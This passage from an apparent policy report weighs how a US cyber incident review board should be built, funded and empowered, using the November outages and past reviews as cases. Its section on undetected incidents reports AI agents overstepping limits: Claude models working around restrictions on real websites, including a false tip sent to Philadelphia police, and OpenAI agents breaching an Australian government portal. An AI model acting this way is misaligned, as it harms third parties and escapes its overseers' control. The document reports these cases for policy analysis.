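Herr proposed a compromise in which a core of full-time members would serve alongside part-time experts, and substitutes with similar expertise would replace anyone who had to sit out a case. The 2023 draft went a short way in this direction. It would have given the board permanent staff, but all the members would have remained part-time, and the outsiders would have received only their travel expenses.

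The choice also affects who can serve. The draft required outside members to hold a security clearance. Wheeler opposed both clearances and the use of classified material, because they would shrink an already small pool of investigators and make the board's work harder to trust. Working without them would suit an inquiry into the Microsoft or JPMorgan Chase outage, where the records are commercial. But it would make the NSA's failure very hard to investigate, and the Salt Typhoon review would have lost much of what American intelligence agencies knew about the hackers. Clearing some members and staff, and publishing everything that is not secret, would probably work better than a single rule for the whole board.

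### Whether companies should have seats

Rep. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, has objected to the old board because of its members' conflicts of interest. He chairs the House Homeland Security Committee until the new Congress begins, so his view matters for any bill that has to pass through the committee.

The board's membership created possible conflicts of interest. Verizon had an expert on the board in January 2024 and was later among the companies that Salt Typhoon targeted. Google, which also had an expert on the board, competes with Microsoft, whose cloud service was the subject of the board's third review. Members might go easy on their employer or be harsh on a rival, and they would see in detail how another company's security failed. Even if every member behaved properly, a company that the board criticized could blame its competitors.

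Companies disagree about whether experts from security companies should sit on the board. John Miller, who represented the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group of 80 technology companies, at the Senate hearing, said his members were split. Some thought these experts were too valuable to leave out because their companies see attacks around the world. Others worried that a few chosen companies would gain, or appear to gain, an advantage over the rest. Miller asked for independent members and a clear, public process for choosing them, and warned that subpoena power might make suspicions of unfair advantage worse. Wheeler wanted an independent board to have subpoena power, but opposed giving it to the board as it stood because company members could appear to be using it against competitors.

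Defenders of the old board can cite its practice of recusal, in which members with a stake in a case step aside. Herr notes that the first voluntary recusals came with the Microsoft review. DHS's 2023 draft would have made recusal mandatory for outside members whose employer had a financial interest in a matter. It would also have required them to file financial disclosures and serve in a personal capacity. DHS also proposed barring them from voting on subpoenas.

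Recusal works well when one or two members have a conflict, but in software many more may have one. Suppose a board has ten outside members and investigates a failure at a large cloud provider. Members from the provider, its rivals, its resellers and its biggest customers would all have a financial interest. If six step aside, the remaining four may be those who know least about cloud computing. Herr's substitutes would fill this gap.

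Herr also told the senators that a board whose members had no possible conflicts of interest would be too far removed from the systems it investigated for its work to mean much. He pointed out that officials buy, approve and run the systems that fail, so they too have reasons to overlook failures. A board of seven officials and no company experts would remove the conflicts that worry Garbarino but leave the government's own.

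The House bill would legally require the board to carry out reviews, which Silvers welcomes. This is a good response to what happened in January 2025, but it does not address Garbarino's concern, because the board could still have members with conflicts of interest.

The NTSB's approach may offer a solution. None of its five members represents an airline or a manufacturer. The NTSB lets those companies send engineers to help investigators establish the facts of a crash, but excludes them from the analysis and the final decision on the cause. For the November ground stop, this would mean taking technical help from L3Harris, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Cisco without letting any of them vote on whose router was at fault. Investigators would still need enough knowledge to notice when a company's engineer was steering them, which is another reason to have permanent staff.

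### Who pays

The old board had no budget separate from CISA's. It therefore didn't have to ask Congress for money, but it depended on an agency with urgent operational work of its own. CISA also lost roughly a third of its staff during 2025. A director who has to choose between staff who respond to attacks and staff who write reports on past ones will be tempted to choose the responders.

The NTSB requests its own funding from Congress each year, and by law it must send Congress a copy of any budget request it makes to the White House. Legislators can therefore see what the board wanted before the president's budget office trimmed it. Herr described the result as a stable budget and a large full-time staff. Congress could give a board in CISA some of this protection through a separate line in the agency's budget, which would stop the director from quietly moving the money elsewhere.

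The 2023 draft did not authorize any particular sum. Press accounts of the ROOT CAUSE Act and Markey's bill give no amounts either.

### The four designs compared

The table compares the two proposals with the old board and the NTSB. "Not reported" means that press accounts don't cover the point, though the bill's text may.

| | Cyber Safety Review Board | Proposed board (House bill) | Markey's board | NTSB |
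|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Executive order, 2021 | Statute, if the bill passes | Statute, if the bill passes | Statute; fully independent under a 1974 law |
| **Location** | Homeland Security, managed by CISA | Within CISA | Independent; coordinates with the Secretary of Commerce | Independent agency |
| **Members** | Seven officials and seven company experts in January 2024, all part-time | Not reported | Five, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five years; at most three from one party | Five, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate for five years; at most three from one party |
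| **Removal** | No protection; the department dismissed all members in January 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though the administration disputes such limits |
| **Funding** | CISA's budget | Not reported; needs money from Congress | Not reported; needs money from Congress | Its own annual appropriation |

Markey plainly borrowed the number of seats, term length, appointment method and party limit from the NTSB. If the terms are staggered so that one seat opens each year, a president fills about four of the five seats over a four-year term but can give only three to the president's own party. This makes the board harder to capture than one appointed by a cabinet secretary, but also slower to start, because the Senate has to confirm five members.

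The House bill is harder to judge because its column has three blanks. "Within CISA" could mean a board much like the old one but established by statute, or a largely self-governing unit that shares CISA's building and payroll.

### The bill's chances before January

The House bill is very unlikely to become law before the 119th Congress ends on January 3. It was introduced 47 days before then, a period that includes Thanksgiving and Christmas. It would first have to get through a committee whose chairman has criticized the board that the new one would replace, and then both chambers would have to find time for it.

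The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee has scheduled a hearing for December 10 on advanced AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The House Committee on Homeland Security's notice, *Not If, But When*, lists four witnesses from outside government, including Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos. Members could ask them whether the country needs an investigations board, but they will not vote on one that day.

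The annual defense bill is the only realistic way to create the board quickly, and lawmakers were still debating its contents in late November. But that debate was about export controls on AI chips, and a board first proposed in mid-November would be a late addition.

The president normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If a bill arrives at the very end of a Congress, and Congress adjourns for good during those ten days, the president can kill the bill by not signing it. Congress cannot override that decision, and the sponsors have to start again.

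### What the new majorities and the administration want

If supporters reintroduce the bill in the 120th Congress, they will need a new lead Republican, because Luttrell announced in September 2025 that he would not run for another term. His departure is a loss, since having a Republican author who had worked on CISA before gave the bill much of its bipartisan standing.

The Democrats who take over both chambers are interested in investigations. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that they promised inquiries and new rules for AI companies at a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2 about AI agents that had hacked into other organizations' systems. Rep. Maxwell Frost of Florida said that companies cannot call their models too powerful to control while leaving gaps in their own security. At least three of the four senators who asked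 for the old board back will be in the new majority, because Wyden, Blumenthal and Slotkin were not up for election in 2026.

Lawmakers who want investigations do not necessarily want an investigations board, since Democratic committee chairs will have their own subpoena power from January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the inquiries that lawmakers say they plan into ten groups, from data centers to Elon Musk's companies. No group is devoted to outages or cyber incidents. The newest entries, from November 22 and 23, are all about the chipmaker Nvidia, which had just reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company.

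A congressional inquiry can begin sooner than a new board and can obtain records. But the politicians who run it have an interest in its findings, and it usually slows once news coverage fades. Still, if Democrats believe their committees can do the job, they may feel less need to spend time on the board.

The board proposal will also have to compete with other AI bills. Johnson describes one, the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November. It would require AI companies to publish and follow safety plans, with civil penalties for violations. At the same hearing, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, asked Congress to require the companies to report serious incidents to federal regulators. Lawmakers who prefer that approach may want a regulator, rather than a separate board, to investigate AI incidents. Others may prefer Markey's version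 to the House one because it directly targets hacks by AI agents and includes stronger powers.

Republicans at the hearing were more cautious. Rep. Eric Burlison of Missouri wanted to know where existing laws fall short before writing new ones, and doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write, because the technology will have changed by then. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, urged Congress to use the laws it already has. Neither argument is a strong objection to an investigations board, which would study failures that have already happened and so would not have to predict how the technology will develop. Its reports could also show Burlison which existing laws are inadequate. Making this case may be the easiest way for supporters to win the Republican votes they need, since ending debate in the Senate has long taken 60 votes.

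The administration's view of the bill is unclear, but its record is discouraging. It emptied the old board and has not refilled it, and its officials have described the November outages as separate technical faults, which gives little sign that they see a need for a standing investigator. However, a board within CISA would give the president's appointees more influence than one outside the government's departments, so the White House might accept the House design and reject Markey's. If the president vetoed the bill, supporters would need many Republican votes to override him, since an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when every member votes.

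### From a signature to a working board

After a president signs the bill, Congress must still fund the board. The government's financial year starts on October 1, and Congress often begins it with a stopgap law that continues the previous year's spending and usually bars new programs. A new agency could therefore wait months for funding. A board within CISA could start work with borrowed staff, which is probably the best practical argument for the House bill's approach.

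The president would nominate all five members of Markey's board, and a president who disliked the law could delay sending nominees to the Senate or send none. Congress can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by setting a deadline for the first appointments or giving some seats automatically to the holders of particular government jobs. It could also copy the NTSB's statute, which lets members stay after their terms end until a successor arrives, but that would only help once the board had members.

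The House bill may leave the choice of members to the Secretary of Homeland Security or to CISA's director, who appointed the old board's members. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Trump had nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief at the software company Palantir, to lead CISA. Palantir is a large federal contractor, so if LoSapio will pick the members or approve their reports, the bill's conflict-of-interest rules should cover the director as well as the board.

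New members would also need ethics checks and, in some cases, security clearances. Before opening a case, they would have to hire investigators and write procedures. The old board got its first members almost nine months after the executive order that created it, and they didn't need Senate confirmation. If Congress moved quickly and a president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, the same pace would mean members took office around April 2028. They would then have less than ten months to establish themselves before the next presidential inauguration, in January 2029.

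## Choosing incidents and obtaining the evidence

The board needs a rule for choosing which incidents to investigate. The Cyber Safety Review Board published three reports in the 35 months before its members lost their seats, about one a year. A new board working at that pace would have to leave nearly every failure it hears about uninvestigated, including some very large ones.

### Who can open a case

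The old board had little control over which incidents it reviewed. Herr told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that it met when the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security wanted a review, and whenever the government formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Such a group is a temporary team of federal agencies, sometimes joined by companies, that manages the response to a serious incident.

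That second route was the closest the old board came to an automatic trigger, but officials still controlled it. Under the Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called PPD-41, a coordination group forms when senior White House security committees call for one, or when two of the agencies that usually take part ask for one. A group must also form if a significant cyber incident hits a company where Homeland Security has already determined that a failure could have catastrophic regional or national effects. Even then, someone in government first has to call the incident significant.

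The old board's choice of incidents drew complaints. Its first review covered a serious flaw in Log4j, a free software component used in a vast number of products. Herr said the report won wide praise, but that some people thought the board had started so early that it was almost taking part in the response. The second review covered Lapsus$, a criminal group that tricked its way into large companies. Some critics asked why the board had picked a group that the industry already knew well, and others asked how it chose cases at all. The board never reviewed the CrowdStrike failure, and every review it opened concerned attackers or a flaw that attackers could exploit.

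The bill that DHS drafted in 2023 would have let the board open a case itself by a two-thirds vote. The smallest board the draft allowed had seven officials and six outsiders, so opening a case would have taken nine votes if everyone took part. The outsiders would have needed three officials to join them to open a case that would embarrass the government.

Press accounts of Markey's bill don't specify who would open a case, but the board's five members would presumably decide for themselves, since they would belong to no department. Johnson reports that the board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, along with weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in regulation. It could also examine near misses, in which somebody "narrowly averted" such a hack.

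The House bill's threshold for reviewing an incident is not public. If Silvers is right that the bill would mandate reviews, its text has to identify which incidents require one. If it required reviews of "major" incidents without defining the term, officials would still choose which incidents to review.

Australia's recently created board, by contrast, reviews an incident only after the initial investigation and response are over, according to UNSW's *IFCyber director appointed to Cyber Incident Review Board* (2026). It can review incidents together if they share, for example, a method of attack or a type of system. Waiting avoids the complaint about the Log4j review, but evidence can disappear in the meantime.

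### Whether accidents count

Under PPD-41, a cyber incident is any event on a network, or carried out through one, that endangers, or is about to endanger, computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. The danger can be a loss of secrecy, unwanted changes or a loss of service. A significant cyber incident is an incident, or a group of related incidents taken together, that is "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to national security interests, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

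Neither definition mentions intent. The directive's opening paragraph lists "malfunction, human error, and acts of nature" alongside malicious activity as dangers to networks. An accident that takes down an important service can therefore be a significant cyber incident. The rest of the directive focuses more on attackers and puts the FBI in charge of investigating the threat, partly because a foreign government may be responsible.

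Federal statute covers accidents less clearly. The Homeland Security Act defines an incident as something that jeopardizes information or a system "without lawful authority." The L3Harris staff installing a router in Arkansas on November 13 were authorized to work on the FAA's network, so on a natural reading the ground stop was not an incident. A lawyer could answer that nobody was authorized to flood the network, but a company that wanted to keep investigators out would have a good argument.

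The DHS draft used this statutory definition but softened its effect by letting the secretary convene the board whenever the secretary thought it necessary, and by referring to an "incident or issue." The wording would matter more in a law that makes reviews compulsory, because the board could be required to review attacks but not accidents. Torres has said he wants both covered. Adding "whatever the cause" to the definition would be the simplest way to do that.

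### The November outages under the harm test

The table below applies PPD-41's harm test to the four November outages. The first two columns come from the public record. The last two are judgements, and officials with more information could reach different ones.

| Outage | Reported effects | Significant? (judgement) | Main doubt (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November 12–13 | Email and other services disrupted in 74 countries for most of a day | Probably, because of harm to the economy | Nobody has published a reliable cost |
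| FAA, November 13 | Nationwide ground stop; about 12,462 cancellations, not all of them due to the stop | Yes, because of harm to the economy and public confidence | Very little |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | Thousands of complaints; payments delayed at several banks; service normal by evening | Probably not | A longer failure at the largest bank could shake confidence in payments |
| NSA, November 17 | An internal classified network degraded; the agency says critical work continued | Impossible to tell from outside | The evidence is secret |

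The FAA ground stop is the easiest case. Travelers across the country were still stuck at airports the weekend after it, according to Scripps News' *Mullin faces lawmakers on cyber threats, immigration enforcement at House hearing* (2026). SecurityWeek describes the six-level severity scale that accompanies PPD-41. The ground stop would reach at least level three, which covers incidents likely to have a demonstrable impact. The JPMorgan Chase failure looks more like level two, which covers incidents that may have an impact.

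Both the old board and the one in the DHS draft could review incidents only on federal civilian systems and on systems outside the federal government. An intelligence agency's network is neither, so if Congress copies that language, the new board will have no authority over the NSA failure.

Markey's board probably could not investigate any of the four incidents, because no public evidence suggests that an AI agent hacked anything in them. Congress could end up with one proposal that grants subpoena power but excludes ordinary outages, and another that may include outages but grants no power to obtain the records.

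A board also could not easily combine the four incidents into one case. PPD-41 allows for "related" incidents, but officials say these were separate. Warner's theory that a rush to patch led to all four would make them related, but testing it would require an investigation. A sensible rule would give the board a few weeks to look for a common cause before it has to decide whether there is one.

The harm test also selects too many cases for a board as slow as the old one. If two of the four outages qualify, such a board would need two years to investigate incidents from just six days in November. The NTSB handles a much larger caseload by investigating most small-plane crashes briefly and reserving long investigations for major accidents. A cyber board could do the same, writing a short factual report on every qualifying incident and fully investigating perhaps two a year.

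Congress could instead set a numerical threshold. The Federal Communications Commission has long required telephone companies to report outages that last at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes of service, equivalent to 30,000 customers for half an hour, whatever the cause. A company can calculate whether an outage meets that threshold, but it is much harder to determine whether an incident caused "demonstrable harm" to public confidence. If the rule considered only the number of users and the length of the outage, an hour without a video game would count the same as an hour without a hospital's records, so different services would need different limits.

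### Who has to report a failure

A board can choose only from incidents it knows about. The November outages were obvious to millions of people, but many serious failures are not, and only some of them have to be reported.

The main federal law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finalizing it and moved its target to May 2026. Unless a final rule has since taken effect, companies still have no duty to report under the law, more than four years after President Biden signed it. The law also relies on the statutory definition of an incident,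 so even a final rule might exclude many accidents.

Some industries have their own reporting rules. Since 2022, banks have had 36 hours to notify their federal regulator of a computer failure that seriously disrupts their business, and the regulators' examples include a failed system upgrade. JPMorgan Chase may well have had to make such a report in November. The public would not normally see the report, and an investigations board might not see it unless Congress provides for sharing.

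For AI companies, California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk. Congress is considering wider duties. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), drawing on Reuters, describes these main provisions:

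- A company would have seven days after discovering a dangerous incident to notify the Commerce Department.
- Commerce would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious threats.
- Reportable events would include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, theft of or other unauthorized access to model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats.

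Commerce would set the exact thresholds after consulting developers, researchers and security officials, according to what appears to be the bill's press release, carried by Capitol Releases. Companies could file a first report early and add to it later, which is a good feature because a company that must explain everything in its first report has a reason to wait.

Moran also worked with Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require a way to shut models down and make companies report serious safety incidents. Nextgov/FCW reports that companies would also have to preserve forensic records. According to a POLITICO article republished by Lieu's office, the threshold is $500 million in annual AI revenue and generally $100 million in computing resources per model. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day.

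The June House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, contains its own reporting duty. Moran told Reuters that a separate bill might pass sooner. None of these duties is federal law yet. H.R. 9333, the bill on AI flaws, instead provides for a voluntary reporting program at NIST.

### When nobody notices

A reporting deadline usually starts when the company discovers an incident, which may be long after it happened. Lawfare cites an average of eight months to identify and contain a data breach. Recent incidents involving AI agents show that a company can fail to notice what its own system does.

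*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

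In one of the actions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the submission, a delay the police called "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

The police had little chance of discovering the tip's origin themselves, because a false tip from a machine looks much like one from a person. Anthropic had the records that could connect the tip to a test. In many incidents with agents, the victim likewise sees one odd event, and only the developer can see where it came from.

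Johnson reports that in June OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, and that the company learned of this in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI first notified the government on September 10, by emailing a general inbox.

Moran's seven-day limit could have shortened only part of that delay. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia after making the discovery in August, so a seven-day rule might have sped that up. However, the bill would require companies to report to the Commerce Department, which would still have had to pass the news on. The limit would not have shortened the weeks between June and August. To do that, a law would have to require companies to check what their agents have been doing, as well as report what they find.

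The harm test also suits these cases poorly. A tip in a spam folder did no demonstrable harm to the country and would rank near the bottom of the PPD-41 scale. It might also fall outside the Kill Switch Act if the small model behind it cost less than $100 million in computing. But it showed that a model under test can contact a murder investigation without its developer noticing for weeks, which is useful to know. That is the strongest argument for letting a board examine near misses, as Markey's bill would. The board would not need to investigate each one fully, but it should be able to collect them and look for patterns.

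### Preserving records and asking questions

After an incident comes to light, the first task is to preserve the evidence. When evidence is destroyed, it is usually by accident. Computers delete old logs to save space, and engineers restoring a service restart machines and change settings.

Investigators may need records from months before an incident. In the Microsoft outage, the company rolled out the defective fix in July, and the servers failed on November 12. If a company keeps a certain kind of log for 90 days, its records on November 12 go back only to August 14, so an order that day to preserve everything would not save the logs from July. The old board faced this problem in its third review, on the 2023 theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained a crucial signing key, and said it no longer had logs from the relevant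 period.

The DHS draft would have let the board use an existing law under which the government can tell a provider of communications or cloud services to keep records for 90 days, renewable once for another 90. That would work for Microsoft's email service, but probably not for the FAA's contractor or a bank's own hardware. A broader power to order any company involved in an incident to keep its records would be one of the least burdensome improvements Congress could make, since preserving a file does not require handing it over.

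The most useful technical data are often routine: settings, test results, records of who changed what, and alarms with accurate times. In the dispute over the ground stop, a copy of the El Dorado settings from before anyone altered them would help considerably in deciding between HPE and L3Harris. The FAA's own network records would be a check on both companies, so the board should collect each party's data separately and compare the times.

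Investigators can learn things from interviews that aren't in the data. A log may show that an engineer approved Microsoft's July fix, but not whether the engineer thought the tests were adequate or how much time the engineer had to review them. Investigators need to hold interviews early, before people forget and before the company settles on an official version of events. They also need to speak to junior staff without a manager in the room.

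### Cooperation and compulsion

The old board could only ask for evidence, but this worked better than one might expect. Microsoft cooperated with the 2023 review, which resulted in a severe report on its security. A company with large government contracts has good reasons not to be seen refusing a request.

*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2024) also shows the limits of relying on voluntary cooperation. The board criticized Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected. Microsoft admitted to the board in November 2023 that the explanation was wrong, but did not update it until March 2024, after repeated questions. A company that depends less on federal business might have stopped answering.

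The main argument for subpoena power is that, without it, a company can decide which documents to provide, and investigators may never learn what it left out. Markey similarly argues that AI developers have "little incentive to disclose their failures." Johnson notes that developers give outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research some access, but control its scope, terms and timing.

The argument against compulsion is that it makes people guarded. A company that expects a subpoena may send every question to its lawyers, answer only what the board literally asked, and tell engineers to put less in writing. The board would then learn less, despite its greater legal power.

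There is evidence that companies are guarded about breaches, though mainly because of lawsuits rather than subpoenas from an investigator. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic specialists. They found that lawyers often direct the response and discourage clear written findings, because a customer who sues might obtain them. If lawsuits already make companies guarded, leaving a board without subpoena power will not make them open, and protecting them from lawsuits would probably help more.

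The DHS draft combined the two approaches. The board first had to ask a company for evidence. If the reply was inadequate, the board's federal members could approve a subpoena by a two-thirds vote, or five votes if all seven took part. They had to consider whether further talks might work, how important the material was, and whether a subpoena would disrupt a criminal case or intelligence work. If the company still refused, the board could ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

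The draft also gave companies a reason to hand over evidence when the board first asked for it. Anything a company provided on request counted as a voluntary submission. The public could not obtain the submission under freedom of information laws, plaintiffs could not use it in court, and regulators could not punish the company based on it alone. Evidence that the board had to subpoena got none of these protections.

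The draft protected companies' candor with the board without letting them hide existing records by sending the board copies. If a stranded passenger sued L3Harris, for example, the passenger could not use a letter the company had written for the board, but could still demand the original network logs from L3Harris. Prosecutors could still pursue the people behind an attack.

The subpoena power did not apply to federal, state or local government bodies, which was a large gap. In the ground stop, the board could have forced L3Harris, but not the FAA, to produce records, even though the FAA's supervision of the contractor is part of the question. A new law should at least require federal agencies to cooperate and to explain any refusal to Congress.

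### How air accident investigators do it

Airlines must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage, recorders and records. NTSB investigators can enter the site, test parts, copy files and issue subpoenas. But the agency cannot fine anybody, and a plaintiff seeking damages cannot use its accident report as evidence. Victims can still sue because the underlying facts remain available to the courts.

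The law also bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings to the public, though the agency publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. Pilots accept being recorded in the cockpit partly because of this rule. A cyber board could similarly quote the relevant parts of recordings and chat messages from engineers handling an outage without publishing the rest.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. This keeps the collection of warnings separate from the investigation of disasters, and a similar system would suit small AI incidents such as the Philadelphia tip.

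The NTSB still has trouble getting evidence from powerful companies, and a subpoena doesn't help when a record was never made or no longer exists. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. On March 13, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to senators that Boeing could not find records of the work done on the panel at its factory in September 2023, and that security video from that time no longer existed. The plane's voice recorder had also recorded over the accident, because it kept only two hours of sound and nobody stopped it in time.

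Homendy's letter also expressed concern that attention to individuals would discourage Boeing's staff from talking. The NTSB had been seeking the names of the workers involved, and she told her investigators to protect the identities of front-line employees. Three months later, Boeing shared unpublished details of the inquiry with reporters. The NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information and said it would use subpoenas to get any records it still needed. Protecting workers' identities while being firm with the company seems right for software investigations too.

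Investigators can put a damaged aircraft in a hangar, but they can't take away Microsoft's servers while millions of people are using them, so they will usually depend on the company to copy the right data. Herr also pointed out that far more of the evidence in cyber cases raises confidentiality concerns.

### Trade secrets and classified material

Companies reasonably fear that handing over technical records could show competitors how their systems work or show attackers how to break them. The DHS draft addressed the first fear by letting companies mark voluntary submissions as proprietary and by providing that they would not lose trade secret protection by disclosing information to the board. The NTSB has somewhat more freedom, because it can publish a trade secret when safety requires it, after warning the company and hearing its objections. A cyber board would need a similar power, or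 a company could keep the cause of an outage out of the report by marking it proprietary.

Another legal protection may already have lapsed. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share information about threats with each other and the government, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress had extended it only to the end of September 2026. Even if Congress has renewed it since, the act covers threats and defenses against them, so it would do little to protect a company explaining its own faulty update.

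The concern that attackers could get the evidence is harder to address, because the board's files would hold details of the weaknesses of many important systems in one place. The draft would have required at least the security that federal rules prescribe for "moderate impact" systems. That seems low for such a collection, especially in a department that had its own leak in October. Some evidence should probably stay on the company's premises, where investigators could inspect it without taking a copy.

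Classified evidence needs separate handling. Australia's board leaves classified information out of its published reviews, as the old American board did. But an agency could use secrecy to cover a mistake. For a case like the NSA's, Congress could require a full classified report for the intelligence committees and a public summary that at least identifies the type of failure. An agency can usually admit to a bad software update or a missing backup without revealing what its network carries.

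## Finding the causes and getting recommendations carried out

Investigators usually begin by arranging the logs and interviews into a timeline. A timeline shows what happened and in what order, but one event can come before another without causing it. To find the causes, they look for the event that set off the incident, the hidden defect that let it do damage, the safeguards that should have stopped it, and the management decisions that left the defect or the weak safeguards in place.

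The 2023 theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's cloud involved all four, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. A hacking group tied to the Chinese government had obtained a signing key, the secret that Microsoft's systems use to mark a login as genuine. The group used the key to forge logins and get into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments, and 503 personal accounts.

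The trigger came in May 2023, when the hackers began using the forged logins. The hidden defect was that the software checking those logins accepted a key meant for consumer accounts for the accounts of companies and government agencies too. Several safeguards also failed. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it had no alarm to tell staff that an old key was still active. It also kept no record of genuine logins to check the forged ones against.

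Microsoft used to replace its consumer keys by hand, but it stopped altogether after that process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021. It had not yet finished the automatic system meant to take over, so the old key stayed in place. This precaution against outages helped spies two years later, which is a good reason to let one board study both accidents and attacks.

### Testing a cause

For each suspected cause, investigators ask whether the incident would still have happened, and on the same scale, without it. The board wrote its main findings this way. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 and the forged logins would have failed. If the software had distinguished consumer keys from business keys, the hackers could still have read consumer mail, but not the State Department's. Both conditions count as root causes because correcting the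 first would have prevented the intrusion and correcting the second would have made it much smaller.

If investigators apply the test mechanically, it counts too many conditions as causes. The theft would not have happened if Microsoft had never offered email, but nobody would call that a cause. Investigators therefore keep only the conditions that somebody could reasonably have changed. The board also interviewed Microsoft's competitors and found that at least one major cloud provider already used each of the main technical protections it recommended, so Microsoft could hardly argue that they were impractical.

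The test can also miss real causes. Suppose a hospital cannot restore its records because the backup disk is dead and the backup software has the wrong password. Fixing either fault alone would leave the backup useless, so testing one fault at a time would wrongly rule out both. Investigators have to remove suspected causes together as well as one at a time. Attackers make the test harder still because they adapt. A group that found the 2016 key had expired might have looked for a newer one, and the board could not rule out that the group had already stolen others.

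Asking for a single root cause tends to end the search at the first plausible answer, and a company can choose the least embarrassing one. It can also make an inquiry look like a failure if one question goes unanswered. Nobody has established how the hackers got Microsoft's key, which many people would call the root cause. The board could still identify several conditions that passed its test, and each one pointed to a repair.

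Microsoft's engineers handled the same gap sensibly, by drawing up and testing 46 hypotheses about the theft, ranging from a dishonest insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove that the theft had happened that way, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. A company can block a method of theft like this without knowing whether the thief used it.

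The company's public statements were less careful. Microsoft said that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails, and did not correct this explanation until March 2024. It had never found a crash dump containing the key, but its customers had reason to think that it had found and fixed the flaw.

### The three completed reviews

The Cyber Safety Review Board relied on interviews, briefings and written answers. As far as its published reports show, it did not examine the affected machines itself.

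| | Log4j | Lapsus$ | Microsoft email |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | July 2022 | August 2023 | April 2024 |
| **Consulted** | Nearly 80 organizations and individuals | Nearly 40 organizations and individuals | 20 organizations |
| **Main finding** | The flaw will remain in some systems for a decade or longer | Simple methods beat the defenses of large, well-funded companies | Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and its security culture was inadequate |
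| **Recommendations** | 19 | 10 | 25 |

Log4j is free software that other programs use to record events. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it that let attackers run their own commands on computers that used it. Volunteers had added the faulty feature in 2013. The board thought that a reviewer with security training might have caught the problem then, but the volunteers lacked the resources for such a review. The organizational cause therefore lay outside any single company, because businesses worldwide depended on software that few of them paid to maintain. The board advised organizations to keep looking for the flaw for years, keep better inventories of the components in their software, and invest in the security of free software.

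The Lapsus$ hackers, some of them teenagers, were active in 2021 and 2022. They often took over a victim's phone number by deceiving or bribing people at phone companies, then received the login codes that the victim's employer sent by text message. The board told companies to stop relying on such codes and asked federal regulators to make phone companies guard against these takeovers. It also recommended programs to steer young people away from cybercrime.

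The board consulted fewer organizations with each review, and its findings became sharper. This is partly because the third review focused on one company, whereas the Log4j review had to address almost everyone who uses software. Wheeler complained to senators about simple conclusions that everybody could accept. Her complaint fits the first two reports much better than the third, which came out less than three months after she testified.

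### From findings to repairs at Microsoft

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee in June 2024 that 16 of the board's 25 recommendations applied to his company and that it would carry out all 16. The changes in the table come mostly from Microsoft's progress reports on the Secure Future Initiative, a security program it announced in November 2023, while the board's review was still under way.

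| Finding | Recommendation | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|---|
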